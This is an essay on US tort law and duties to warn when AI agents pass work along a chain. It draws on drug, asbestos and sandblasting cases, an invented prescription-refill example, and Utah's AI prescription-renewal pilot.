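# Duties to warn downstream parties in chains of cooperating AI agents

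## What a chain of agents is, and what a duty to warn requires

An AI agent is a language model running in a software loop in which it plans a step, uses a tool, takes in the result and plans again. Agents from different companies form a chain when they pass work to one another, with each model, agent and company working on what the one before it supplied. Each handoff is a message, summary or plan that one agent gives the next in place of the full record, and any handoff can leave out safety information. In American law, a duty to warn is a legal duty to tell others about a danger that one knows of or should know of. Someone who suffers harm because a warning was missing or inadequate can sue for failure to warn.

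In an invented example, Company M trains a language model and sells access to it. Company A builds a prescription-refill agent on M's model and runs it for doctors' practices. A pharmacy's agent, B, fills the orders that A's agent sends, and a patient takes the medicine. M has test results showing that the model sometimes misreads dose units (for example, it reads micrograms as milligrams, which makes the dose a thousand times too large). A's agent has written "no refill until the kidney test is back" in its own record on one patient. The handoff to B contains the patient's name, the drug and the dose, but not M's test results or the note about the kidney test, and B fills the order.

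Chains like this are still fairly uncommon. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, consulted a selection of companies and found that few were deliberately connecting agents to one another in mid-2026. When a routing agent did hand a query to a specialist agent, it usually passed on the full original context, so a note was unlikely to be lost. But looser arrangements are already possible. Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, points to protocols from Google and OpenAI that let a coordinating agent pick specialist agents from other companies while a job is running, so that no human chooses the combination. Company A might then not know that the pharmacy's agent was involved, which would make it hard to warn the pharmacy.

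### Product warnings and task warnings

M's test results are a product warning, meaning information about a danger of a model or agent in general. They apply to every customer, so M could put them in its documentation once. The kidney-test line is a task warning, meaning information about the current job. It concerns one patient in one week, M could not have known it, and it goes out of date as soon as the laboratory reports its results.

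Product-liability law developed around product warnings. California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), directs jurors to risks that were known or knowable when the defendant made, distributed or sold the product. An outstanding kidney test is not such a risk, but it is the kind of information handoffs mostly have to pass on, because a handoff concerns a particular job.

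Which body of law covers the lost line depends partly on whether the agent is treated as a product or a service. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, put inadequate product warnings under product liability, and harm from a service under negligence, where the court asks whether the provider used reasonable care. Software has features of both products and services, and they think agents become more like services as they become more autonomous. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, reaches a similar conclusion. Yao keeps ordinary warning doctrine for cases where a person uses AI as a tool and controls each step, but turns to professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation (carelessly giving someone false information that they then rely on) where the person and the system plan together. Yao is writing about a person and an AI system,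 so extending this to two agents is an analogy, but I think a fair reader would accept it for the refill case. If a nurse had phoned in the refill and forgotten to mention the hold, the patient would sue over careless work rather than a defective product.

Product law can still apply, though. Suppose A knows that its agent drops a hold from one handoff in two hundred. That error rate is a general property of the agent, so A arguably owes the pharmacy either a product warning about it or a better agent.

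### The elements of a claim

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs outside contract, is mostly state law in the United States, and judges made much of it case by case. Lawyers looking for the general rule often start with the Restatements, in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practitioners, summarises the case law field by field. Courts may find the Restatements persuasive but are not bound by them. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, judges often treat them as if they were statutes. But courts do not always follow them. Sharkey (2024) notes in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that courts never widely adopted the demanding new test for design defects in the 1998 Restatement on products liability.

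California's jury instructions list the elements of failure to warn in a usable order. Suppose the model did misread micrograms and the patient sues M.

**Duty.** The patient must show that M made, distributed or sold the product, that the danger was substantial in some intended or reasonably foreseeable use, and that ordinary users would not have recognised it. The patient needs no contract with M. Sharkey traces this to *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early twentieth-century case that let injured drivers and pedestrians sue a carmaker that had dealt only with the dealership. (For prescription drugs the maker's warning goes to the prescriber instead of the patient, under the learned intermediary rule.)

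**What was known or knowable.** In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), the California Supreme Court allowed defendants to bring evidence that nobody could have known of the risk at the time. But California holds a manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in the field, so being unaware of published science is no defense. This element is easy to prove against M, because M has the test results. It may be hard to prove against A. If M kept the results private and nobody else had found the same error, A can argue that no expert would have known of it.

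The jury usually decides whether a warning is adequate. A line in M's documentation saying that the model "can make mistakes" is a general warning, but it would not prompt anyone at A to build a check on dose units. A specific warning with an instruction to compare units against a second source would prompt them to build one.

**Causation.** The missing warning must have been a substantial factor in the harm, and M is not liable if the injury would have happened anyway. In a chain, the plaintiff must prove that M's warning would have reached A, that A would have added a unit check, and that the check would have caught this order. In *Mize v. Mentor Worldwide* (2020), a medical-device case, a California appeals court similarly said that the plaintiff would ultimately have to prove that reports to the federal drug regulator would have reached her doctors in time to prevent her injuries. To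 get the case started, she only had to allege a causal connection.

The same element distinguishes the two warnings. If the model read the dose correctly and the patient fell ill because of failing kidneys, M's silence about units did not cause the illness. And if the pharmacy had set up B to ignore all holds, A could argue that including the kidney-test line would not have changed the outcome.

**Harm.** The patient's injury satisfies this one. Losses that consist only of money are another matter, discussed below.

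### Negligence and strict liability

A patient can usually plead failure to warn in negligence or in strict liability. A defendant is liable in negligence for falling short of reasonable care, whereas the seller of a defective product is strictly liable even if the seller was careful. Unlike its strict-liability counterpart, California's negligence instruction, *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2025), therefore includes the question of whether a reasonable manufacturer, distributor or seller in the same circumstances would have given the warning.

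The difference can matter. Suppose M left the unit error out of its documentation because it was rare and a longer list of warnings would have gone unread. A jury might find that sensible, and then M was not negligent. Under California's strict-liability rule the good reason is immaterial, provided that a warning was feasible and its absence caused the injury. (Even there, a risk can be too remote or speculative to require a warning, at least in the drug cases.)

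In practice the two claims are similar. Judging a missing warning requires looking at what the maker knew and what it told people, whereas a badly cast machine part is defective whatever its maker knew. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court described warning claims as more "rooted in negligence" than claims over design or manufacture. Sharkey reports that most American courts now apply a reasonableness test to warnings. The patient therefore faces much the same dispute over M's files under either claim.

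### Whose duty it is

None of these duties can belong to the software. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* gives the usual position: only a legal person, human or corporate, can owe a duty or pay damages, and an AI agent is neither. The vocabulary is a trap here, because "agent" is also an old legal term. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the Restatement of Agency, which defines agency as a relationship between one person and another who agrees to act on the first one's behalf. A's refill agent cannot agree to anything in that sense. A "duty of the agent" to pass on the kidney-test line is a duty of company A, or of the practice that put the agent to work. (Whether A *knows* what its agent wrote down is a separate difficulty.)

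Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, a defendant may still argue that its own conduct did not lead to the injury or that others share responsibility. If M, A and the pharmacy are all sued, each can therefore try to blame the other two.

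### Dividing the loss

Juries commonly assign each party a percentage of fault, and the state's rules then determine how much each party owes. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main rules, which produce quite different results. Suppose the patient's loss is $100,000, and the jury puts 55% of the fault on A, 25% on the pharmacy, 10% on M and 10% on the patient, who ignored two reminders about the test. A is bankrupt and can pay nothing.

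| Rule | What the patient can collect |
| --- | --- |
| Several liability: each defendant owes only its own share | $35,000 |
| Joint and several liability: any defendant at fault owes the whole award | $90,000 |
| Joint and several liability only for a defendant with at least 51% of the fault | $35,000 |
| Contributory negligence: a victim with any fault gets nothing | $0 |

The first three rows assume comparative negligence, which deducts the patient's own 10% share of the fault from the damages. In the second row, the patient could collect the full $90,000 from M, whose share of the fault was also 10%, and M would then have to pursue the pharmacy for part of it.

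Several liability also makes records more valuable. The patient can collect from M under joint and several liability by proving that M bore some fault, but several liability also requires evidence of how much fault each party bore. Srinivasan argues that exchanges between agents typically go unlogged, and that without a record of each handoff a court has no evidence for apportioning fault.

Jurors may also blame the AI system itself, even though the law does not let it bear fault. Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 American participants two accidents each involving generative AI, and 36% of them assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot bear fault and asked them to divide it again. Depending on the counting method, blame moved to the victim or the AI's user in 27% to 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI. Participants took the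 survey alone, without lawyers or other jurors, so the size of the effect in a real trial is unknown. The experiment also treated the model's developer and its deployer as one party, reasoning that companies will settle the split between them by contract. M and A may well do so, but the patient still needs to know whom to sue.

### When the only loss is money

Under the economic loss rule, American courts usually refuse tort damages for purely financial loss and leave it to contract. The rule doesn't apply to the refill example because someone gets hurt. But many agent failures will not cause physical injury. Herbosch (2025) observes in *Liability for AI Agents* that cases of physical harm are only a small fraction of AI applications.

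If A's agent instead handled invoices and the lost line were "do not pay until the supplier confirms the new bank account", B could end up paying a fraudster. The handoff would have failed in the same way, but the company that lost the money would probably have to rely on its contracts, and Hyperdimensional points out that software makers routinely disclaim all liability in theirs. A company with no contract with A would be even worse off. Negligent misrepresentation can sometimes get around the bar on tort claims for purely financial loss, which is another reason Yao's choice of that doctrine matters for task warnings.

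### No ruling yet

As of early December 2026, no published ruling appears to deal with a warning lost between cooperating agents. Solicitors Journal, writing after July 2026, found no case directly on point even for the wider question of who is liable when an AI agent causes loss. Commentators disagree about how much that matters. Herbosch thinks existing tort law needs only targeted refinements for AI agents, while Srinivasan thinks the current frameworks assume a single agent and are already out of date. Herbosch's view looks right for M's test results, which fit the existing elements of tort fairly easily. The kidney-test line is harder, and for now the closest authority on it comes from cases about drugs, asbestos and pumps.

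## Prescription drugs: when warning the doctor is enough

In most of the United States, the maker of a prescription drug must warn doctors, rather than patients, about its dangers. If the maker has warned doctors adequately, a patient whose doctor didn't pass on the warning can sue the doctor but not the maker. This is called the learned intermediary rule, and courts also apply it to many medical devices. If a similar rule covered the refill chain, the drug's maker could meet its duty by warning the person or system that now does the doctor's job, even if that is Company A's agent.

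### The case that named the rule

The phrase "learned intermediary" comes from *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish* (1967), a federal appeals case that the drug maker lost in the Eighth Circuit. Later courts usually date the ruling to 1966. The plaintiff, Maxine Cornish, had taken the drug Aralen every day for about four years, and it permanently damaged her sight. Aralen destroys cells in the retina in a small share of patients.

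Sterling argued that it had no duty to warn about a risk to only a few unusually sensitive people. Some courts had accepted that argument for goods sold over the counter, since a label about an allergy is useless to shoppers who don't know they have it. The judges replied that a prescription drug is different because the buyer's doctor can watch for symptoms and stop the drug in time. They called the doctor a "learned intermediary", a phrase that began as a reason for requiring a warning.

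Sterling had given a limited warning in 1960, when it added retinal damage to a product card that its sales representatives handed out, but the jury could conclude that doctors rarely looked at the cards and might miss a change. Sterling wrote to every doctor only in January 1963, a month after Cornish's last dose. The court upheld an $80,000 judgment. It also refused to let Sterling blame Cornish's doctors for not keeping up with the medical literature, because a manufacturer that fails to make reasonable efforts to warn is liable whatever the doctors did.

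If M adds a line about dose units to a documentation page that developers read once, during setup, the line looks a lot like the product card. A message to every customer with a medical product would be closer to the letter.

### What the doctor adds

In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), Judge Wisdom gave the reasons courts and lawyers still cite for why warning the doctor is enough. Prescription drugs are complicated, and a doctor has the training to understand a warning about them. The doctor also knows the patient, and so can use both kinds of knowledge to make an "individualized medical judgment bottomed on a knowledge of both patient and palliative".

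In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, the California Supreme Court explained that once a maker has adequately warned the doctor, the doctor is responsible for telling the patient what they need to know to make an informed choice (Groban, 2024). A doctor who fails to do so can face a malpractice claim.

In effect, the doctor turns product warnings into task warnings. Suppose the label on the refill patient's drug warns that people with weak kidneys need a lower dose. The doctor reads that, looks at the patient's last results and writes "no refill until the kidney test is back". The drug's maker could not have written that note. The rule covers the maker's warning to the doctor, so it doesn't address whether the doctor's note will get from the record to the pharmacy.

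The American Law Institute put the rule into section 6(d) of its 1998 Restatement on products liability. It requires makers to warn the health-care providers who are "in a position to reduce the risks of harm". Makers must warn the patient directly if they know, or have reason to know, that providers will not be in that position. Because this test depends on what the intermediary can do, it is easier to apply to software than a test based on holding a medical license.

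### When the doctor is missing or passive

In *Reyes*, a nurse at a county clinic in Mission, Texas, gave eight-month-old Anita Reyes two drops of Wyeth's oral polio vaccine in May 1970, with no doctor involved. The vaccine contained live virus, which in rare cases causes the disease. About two weeks later Anita fell ill with polio, which left her paralysed from the waist down. Wyeth had put a warning in every package, and the nurse had read the package directions. But the clinic's nurses did not pass warnings on to families, and Anita's mother heard nothing about the risk.

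Wyeth argued that warning the Texas health department was enough. Wisdom disagreed, because nobody at the clinic had weighed the risks for this child. A witness for Wyeth had said that the industry knew most people got the vaccine in mass programs or county clinics. Wyeth therefore had to warn the parents or see that the health department did. Wisdom added that the court might have had to decide differently if Wyeth had neither known nor had reason to know how clinics gave out the vaccine. The ruling followed *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (Merrill, 1968), in which a man said he had caught polio from a vaccine that a pharmacist gave him at a mass clinic in Montana.

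Contraceptives produced a second exception. In *MacDonald v. Ortho* (1985), a woman had a stroke after about three years on the pill. The booklet that came with her pills mentioned blood clots but not strokes. The highest court in Massachusetts held that the maker owed her a direct and adequate warning. Healthy women often choose the pill themselves and may see the prescriber only once a year, so the doctor plays a smaller part than in treating an illness. Reed Smith (1997), a law firm writing from the drug makers' side, acknowledged that some courts took this view, though many others have rejected it.

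The New Jersey Supreme Court added an exception for advertising in *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999). Wyeth had promoted Norplant, a contraceptive implant, directly to women. The court held that a maker that markets a drug to patients cannot rely on the doctor alone to warn them. But it would presume the maker's warning was adequate if the maker had followed FDA rules on advertising and labels.

West Virginia's highest court declined to adopt the rule at all in *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson v. Karl* (2007), a case about a patient who died days after starting a heartburn drug. The majority thought consumer advertising and changes in medical practice had removed the reasons for the rule. No other state seems to have rejected it outright, and West Virginia's legislature adopted it by statute in 2016.

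### Whose decision must a better warning change?

In *Reyes*, the court presumed that the parents would have acted on a warning unless Wyeth could show otherwise. Michelle Himes had more to prove. After at least nine drugs had failed to help her severe depression, her doctor gave her electroconvulsive therapy 26 times. Himes said the treatment caused permanent brain damage and memory loss, and that the device's maker, Somatics, had not disclosed those risks to the doctor. But the doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment anyway.

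Somatics argued that this ended the case, and the trial court agreed. A federal appeals court then asked the California Supreme Court whether state law required proof that the doctor would have decided differently. Groban answered that it did not. A patient can also win by showing that the doctor would have passed on the stronger warning and that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have refused the treatment, even if the doctor still recommended it.

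The patient's own word is not enough, because someone who has been injured will naturally believe they would have said no. The jury has to consider how ill the patient was, what alternatives there were and how the doctor would have presented the risk. Groban thought a prudent person might rarely turn down a last-resort treatment that could save their life. The refill patient would have a much easier case, because most people would wait a few days for a kidney test if told why it mattered.

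The ruling covers only prescription drugs and devices. It also leaves open what happens when the doctor would never have read the warning, which Somatics said was true of Himes's doctor.

### A doctor who uses an AI tool

No court in these cases had to decide whether software can be a learned intermediary, so what follows is argument by analogy. The rule applies most easily when A's agent only drafts the refill and the patient's own doctor decides, because the drug's maker is still warning a doctor.

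Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, think the rule may still protect an AI developer when a clinician exercises independent judgment before any advice reaches the patient. M and A, the companies behind the tool, would then owe their warnings about it to the doctor.

Several scholars think that applying this rule to clinical AI asks too much of doctors. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, a 2026 article on clinical misdiagnosis, calls it a "structural misapplication". The rule assumes that doctors can judge the information they receive. But when a language model supports its advice with fluent, invented evidence, the developer is better placed than a busy clinician to detect the failure. *Beyond Automation*, another 2026 article, treats the rule as a useful analogy that works less well when the clinician cannot realistically verify what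 the system did. Tschider (2025), in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, warns that if courts rely on physicians' expertise anyway, more injured patients will go without compensation.

How much a warning to the doctor helps depends on the error. Suppose the agent drafts a refill for 50 milligrams when the record lists 50 micrograms. The doctor can catch this by opening the record, and is far more likely to do so if M has warned that the model misreads dose units. M can reasonably rely on the doctor here, provided its warning is specific. But if the agent summarises a thousand pages of history and leaves out one old allergic reaction, the doctor could find the omission only by reading the full history. A warning does little in that case, so M and A need to make such omissions less likely.

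### A human who approves with little review

Now suppose the patient's doctor is gone, and a clinician employed by A approves the agent's refills from a queue. The clinician handles 200 an hour, or one every 18 seconds. The screen shows the name, drug and dose but not the agent's note about the kidney test.

This clinician may well have the training to understand every warning on the label. The nurse in *Reyes* presumably did too, but her qualifications did not help Wyeth because she made no judgment about the individual child. Other courts have accepted nurses as learned intermediaries, as a Texas appeals court did in *Wyeth-Ayerst v. Medrano* (2000) for a nurse practitioner working under a supervising physician's delegated authority. The difference lies in the work rather than the job title, and this clinician's 18 seconds with no file is close to the assembly line that Wisdom described.

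What the maker knows also matters. If quick approvals became common knowledge in the drug industry, a drug maker would be in Wyeth's position and could no longer count on the approver. M may be further removed. It sells model access to all kinds of developers and might not know what A's approval screen looks like, which is the situation Wisdom left open. M could less easily plead ignorance if A had asked for its help in designing the queue.

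Utah has been testing human approval on real prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot in which Doctronic's AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. In the first phase, physicians check each renewal. According to TechTarget, state data show that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28% to a physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. So they disagreed with a recommended renewal in about six or seven of every hundred cases.

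That is real review, and a physician who does it looks like a learned intermediary. But the evidence is thin, because the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle also told Fierce Healthcare that "the AI is still doing all the work", which could undermine the company if it ever argues that its physicians exercised independent judgment.

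Physician review is also due to shrink. According to a summary by the pharmacy-benefits company Healthesystems, the contract has physicians check renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to the pharmacy, then review each decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. The founders instead told Fortune (2026) that physicians would check 250 renewals for each category of medication and then a random 10% sample. In both versions, most patients would eventually get their drugs before any physician had looked at the renewal. A later review can reveal a pattern of errors, but the reviewer can't act as an intermediary for a patient who has already taken the drug.

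An approver may also be blamed for errors that nobody could have expected them to catch. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) calls it a "legal fiction" to treat AI as merely advisory and hold the clinician liable, since clinicians will miss most of its errors in daily practice. This is a strong objection to A's queue, because if A sets the pace and decides what the screen shows, a court has good reason to look at A's conduct before the approver's.

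### An agent with nobody in between

*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that physicians were still checking every refill in the Utah pilot, but that Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. Doctronic's agent would then be the only intermediary between the drug's maker and the patient. Could the maker satisfy its duty to warn by warning the agent?

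Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) makes the case for yes. The law firm, writing from the drug makers' side, argues that the rule rests on doctors knowing more about drugs than patients do, and that the same reasoning could extend to AI acting on its own. Makers might need to publish warnings in formats designed for AI systems. The argument is strong on **expertise**, because A can load every current drug label into its agent and update them overnight. The agent would therefore not miss a revised product card the way Cornish's doctors could have.

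It is reasonable to worry about an agent's accuracy. Etkin and Joralemon cite a study in which nearly three-quarters of ChatGPT's answers to drug questions were incomplete or wrong, including one that missed a dangerous interaction between Paxlovid and the blood-pressure drug verapamil. But the study was published in 2024 and tested models that are now far out of date. An agent can probably match a doctor's expertise more easily than the doctor's other qualifications.

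**Knowing the patient** depends on access to the patient's health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require this access. Without it, an agent has to rely largely on what patients report, and they do not always know that a test is outstanding. In the refill example, A's agent had the information, but the pharmacy's agent, B, released the drug without it. A doctor normally has the medical knowledge, the patient's history and the power to refuse, whereas a chain can spread these over several companies. The drug's maker could then warn an agent that has the right knowledge but no control over the final step.

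A could test whether an agent makes an **individual judgment** by giving it two patient files that are identical except for the kidney result. If the agent renews both prescriptions, it is not weighing the risk for each patient, however personal its message sounds. If it reliably withholds the risky renewal, it is doing more for that patient than the clinic did for Anita Reyes. Human doctors, however, tend to make different mistakes from one another, while M's model may misread a unit the same way in every practice that uses A's agent. In that case, no doctor at another practice would catch the error.

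The analogy fails because a doctor owes the patient a duty and software does not. If a doctor fails to pass on a warning, the patient can sue and a licensing board can discipline the doctor. Software has no money to pay damages. If a court excused the drug's maker because it had warned the agent, and nobody else took on the doctor's duty, the patient could be left with no one to sue. Etkin and Joralemon, however, read the existing cases as saying that the maker owes its duty directly to the patient when there is no clinician in between. They add that the law on what AI developers owe patients in that situation is unsettled.

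Doctors in Utah and elsewhere have raised a version of this concern. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that the state was in effect giving "something that is not human a medical license". Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern. They wanted the state to halt the program because of the risks of side effects and drug interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in April with its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state refused to halt the program, and the law firm Hooper Lundy quotes its finding that the system was "operating safely at the standard of care".

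### Putting the deployer in the doctor's place

One reply is that the patient can sue A. Companies can owe duties, keep records and buy insurance, and Doctronic has partly accepted this role. Fortune reports that Doctronic's malpractice policy covers the AI. In an interview with IT Brief UK, its co-founder Adam Oskowitz said of harm to patients, "we will take the risk".

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* notes that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for the system. According to the article's abstract, Utah also agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company as long as the company keeps to the contract. This agreement doesn't protect Doctronic from patients' lawsuits, but it removes one of the pressures that keep doctors careful. The disclaimer might not protect the company either. Lanphear, a product-liability defense lawyer,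 wrote in 2026 that telling users not to rely on a health tool may do little good if its design encourages them to.

A deployer that replaces the doctor should have to take on the doctor's obligations. It should accept a professional duty to each patient, including a duty to explain the risks, and carry enough insurance to pay for a serious injury. Its agent also needs the patient's file and the power to stop a refill. If A meets those conditions, letting the drug's maker rely on it seems reasonable, because the patient loses little compared with having a doctor. If A disclaims everything in its terms, the maker should still have to warn the patient directly, as Wyeth had to. A's advertising could have the same effect. If the maker and A jointly promoted refills without a doctor's visit, *Perez* would weigh against the maker.

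Proving causation could be easier with an agent than with a doctor. Himes's lawyers had to ask what her doctor would have done with a warning he never got. A could run the same version of its agent a hundred times on the same patient file with the stronger warning added. If the agent withheld the refill in 80 of those runs, the patient would have good evidence that the warning would probably have prevented the injury. If the agent renewed the prescription every time but showed the patient the risk, the patient could still use the argument that worked for Himes and show that a prudent person would have waited.

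All of this depends on A having kept the model version, the instructions and the file. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, a 2026 economics paper, makes the medical record central to liability when AI acts as the doctor. If the record can separate the AI's errors from the patient's failure to follow instructions and from the natural course of the disease, making the AI side pay for its errors gives it the right incentives. With a cruder record, the same payments also compensate patients for harm caused by their own carelessness. For example, unless A logged the two reminders about the kidney test that the refill patient ignored, a court could not tell how much of the harm the patient caused.

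Even if a deployer fully takes the doctor's place, that solves only the drug maker's side of the problem. M's warning about dose units goes to A as a business customer. Whether M must also warn anyone else depends on the sophisticated intermediary rule, which lets a supplier rely on an informed buyer only if it actually and reasonably does so.

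## Raw asbestos: when a supplier may rely on its buyer to warn

The California Supreme Court adopted the sophisticated intermediary rule in 2016, in *Webb v. Special Electric*. During the 1970s, Special Electric brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, the country's oldest and largest maker of asbestos products. A South African mining company shipped the crocidolite directly to Johns-Manville's plants, so Special Electric earned a commission without handling the material.

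Johns-Manville's plant in Long Beach made a cement pipe called Transite. The formula did not call for crocidolite asbestos, but traces got in when the plant recycled scraps of other products into the mix. A distributor sold the pipe to a supply company, where William Webb handled it between 1969 and 1979 while working in the warehouse and driving a truck. The pipe gave off dust and had no warning label, and nobody told Webb that the dust could cause cancer. In 2011 he learned that he had mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by inhaling asbestos.

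The jury found Special Electric liable for failing to warn and assigned it 18% of the fault, with 49% going to Johns-Manville and 33% to others. The trial judge then threw out the verdict against Special Electric, which had argued that a buyer as knowledgeable as Johns-Manville needed no warning. An appeals court reversed the judge's decision, and the Supreme Court agreed, restoring the verdict.

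### What the supplier has to prove

The seller of a hazardous material still has a duty to warn about it when it ends up inside someone else's product. Under *Webb*, a supplier can meet its duty to end users through its buyer if it proves two things:

1. It gave the buyer an adequate warning, or it sold to a buyer that it knew was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger.
2. It actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people further down the chain.

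The word "actually" matters. A supplier that never thought about the end users did not rely on anyone to warn them, even if its buyer would have been a sensible choice. Whether reliance was reasonable is usually a question for the jury, and the court took three factors from the Restatements:

- How serious the harm could be, and how likely. If the material is extremely dangerous, the supplier may have to do more, such as asking how the buyer warns its own customers.
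- How likely the buyer is to pass the warning on. The buyer's knowledge and reputation count, and so does any commercial reason to keep quiet. It helps the supplier if the buyer has its own legal duty to warn, but the supplier cannot ignore signs that the warning won't get through.
- Whether the supplier could effectively warn the end users itself.

Special Electric had not proved either part clearly enough to overturn the jury's verdict, even though its buyer, Johns-Manville, was an expert. Johns-Manville had known since the 1930s that asbestos was dangerous, and it had its own research department. But no evidence showed that it knew about the especially acute risks of crocidolite. The evidence conflicted on whether Special Electric had consistently warned Johns-Manville, and at least one Special Electric salesperson had told customers that crocidolite was safer than other types.

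The evidence of reliance was even weaker. Special Electric never put this defense to the jury, and nothing in the record suggested that it had relied on Johns-Manville to warn people like Webb. A former Johns-Manville employee testified that the company had failed to warn its own workers before the mid-1970s, so the jury could have found any reliance unreasonable.

### Reliance that worked

The rule goes back to comment n to section 388 of the Second Restatement of Torts (1965). Under it, a warning to the buyer is enough only if the supplier has good reason to expect it to reach the people in danger. This is stricter than the version for prescription drugs, under which a drug maker has usually done enough once it has adequately warned the doctor.

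The California Supreme Court illustrated the comment with *Persons v. Salomon* (1990), a case about ski bindings that failed to release in a fall. The maker knew its bindings did not work properly with certain untreated plastic boots. It had taught the rental shop to recognise and treat those boots but had not warned skiers. An appeals court accepted the lack of a direct warning because the maker had no effective way to reach the skiers and the shop had its own legal duty to them.

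In *Hoffman v. Houghton Chemical Corp* (Marshall, 2001), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld a verdict for three chemical companies after an explosion at an ink factory killed two workers. Two of the companies had given the factory safety data sheets about sparks and static electricity, and one had also put warnings on its drums. The factory held safety meetings, and a foreman and his son passed on the warnings in Portuguese to workers who knew little English. The factory had also written a data sheet for its own customers. In practice it was careless about safety, but there was no evidence that the suppliers knew that.

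The buyers in *Hoffman* and *Webb* both understood their materials but fell short on safety. The suppliers in *Hoffman* could show what they had told the buyer and why they expected it to pass the information on. Special Electric, the supplier in *Webb*, could show neither.

### When the buyer or user should already know

All seven justices in *Webb* agreed that the verdict should stand, but they split five to two over whether a supplier may omit a warning because its buyer *should* have known about the danger.

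The majority thought it pointless to require a supplier to tell an expert buyer what the buyer already knows. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye, joined by Justice Chin, replied that a warning to the buyer costs almost nothing, since the supplier can print it in the offer or contract, or on the packaging. They would have required the supplier either to warn the buyer or to actually know that the buyer was aware of the danger. Otherwise, every company in a chain could assume that the next one knew, and none would give a warning.

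Johns-Manville shows how a buyer's expertise can mislead a supplier. The company mined chrysotile, a less dangerous type of asbestos, in Quebec, where mesothelioma caused only about 0.4% of deaths among miners and millers. Experts at the trial estimated that crocidolite, another type, was five to 500 times as dangerous as chrysotile. A supplier could easily have assumed that a company with its own asbestos mine knew all about asbestos.

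A separate defense, the sophisticated user rule, applies when the injured person knew or should have known about the danger. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the California Supreme Court applied it to bar a certified technician's claim against an air-conditioning manufacturer, because technicians generally knew about the refrigerant risk. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1244. Affirmative Defense* (2023), jurors consider the injured person's position, training, experience, knowledge and skill. Marshall explained that the two defenses differ because a supplier that properly relies on an intermediary has satisfied its duty to warn, whereas a supplier has no duty to warn a sophisticated user.

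The user defense would rarely help an AI company against a patient. M might use it against one of A's engineers who took a dose recommended directly by the model, but the refill patient has no reason to know how language models handle units.

### What counts as a warning from a model provider

According to Morrison Foerster's *California Adopts the Sophisticated Intermediary Doctrine* (2016), *Webb* could apply to many types of component supplier. No court seems to have applied it to an AI model, so the following example is an analogy. Suppose M sells access to its model to 5,000 companies, including A. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the problem M and its buyers would face: developers know how their models fail but not how people will use them, while users know their own plans but may not know about the failures.

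M could put a warning in its technical documentation, in its usage policy (the rules on what customers may do with the model) or in a system card (a published report on how a company tested a model and what it found). A warning isn't adequate just because it appears in one of these documents. A Texas case about sandblasting shows how an accurate warning can still fail.

In *Humble Sand & Gravel, Inc. v. Gomez* (2004), Hecht described a small family business that sold flint for blasting rust and dirt off metal. Blasting breaks flint into invisible particles that cause silicosis, an incurable lung disease. The company knew this but copied a competitor's label, which warned only that the product might injure users' health if they didn't use "proper protective equipment". Raymond Gomez, who worked for one of its customers, read the label and asked his foreman about it. The foreman said he would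 be fine with his hood and mask. Gomez wore the hood for blasting but took it off to shovel up the dust, because he thought it was ordinary dust that a paper mask would keep out. He developed silicosis. In 1993 the company switched to a label that named the disease, said it was fatal and required an air-supplied hood at all times.

A usage policy that required "appropriate human oversight" for medical uses would have the same weakness as the first label. A could claim that it had complied because its clinician approves each refill, even at a rate of one every 18 seconds. M could give a better warning by describing the unit error, stating how often it happened in testing and telling A to compare every dose with the original record. If M found that the error was much more common with abbreviated units, it should include that too.

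The sales pitch also matters. If M's sales staff told A that the model was "safe for prescribing", a court could treat that statement much like the claim that crocidolite was safer.

### What agent developers disclose

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information about 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. They looked for eight types of information on safety, evaluation and social impact for each agent, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries.

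| Public information | Agents, out of 30 |
| --- | --- |
| No internal safety results | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| No documented default for disclosing that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |

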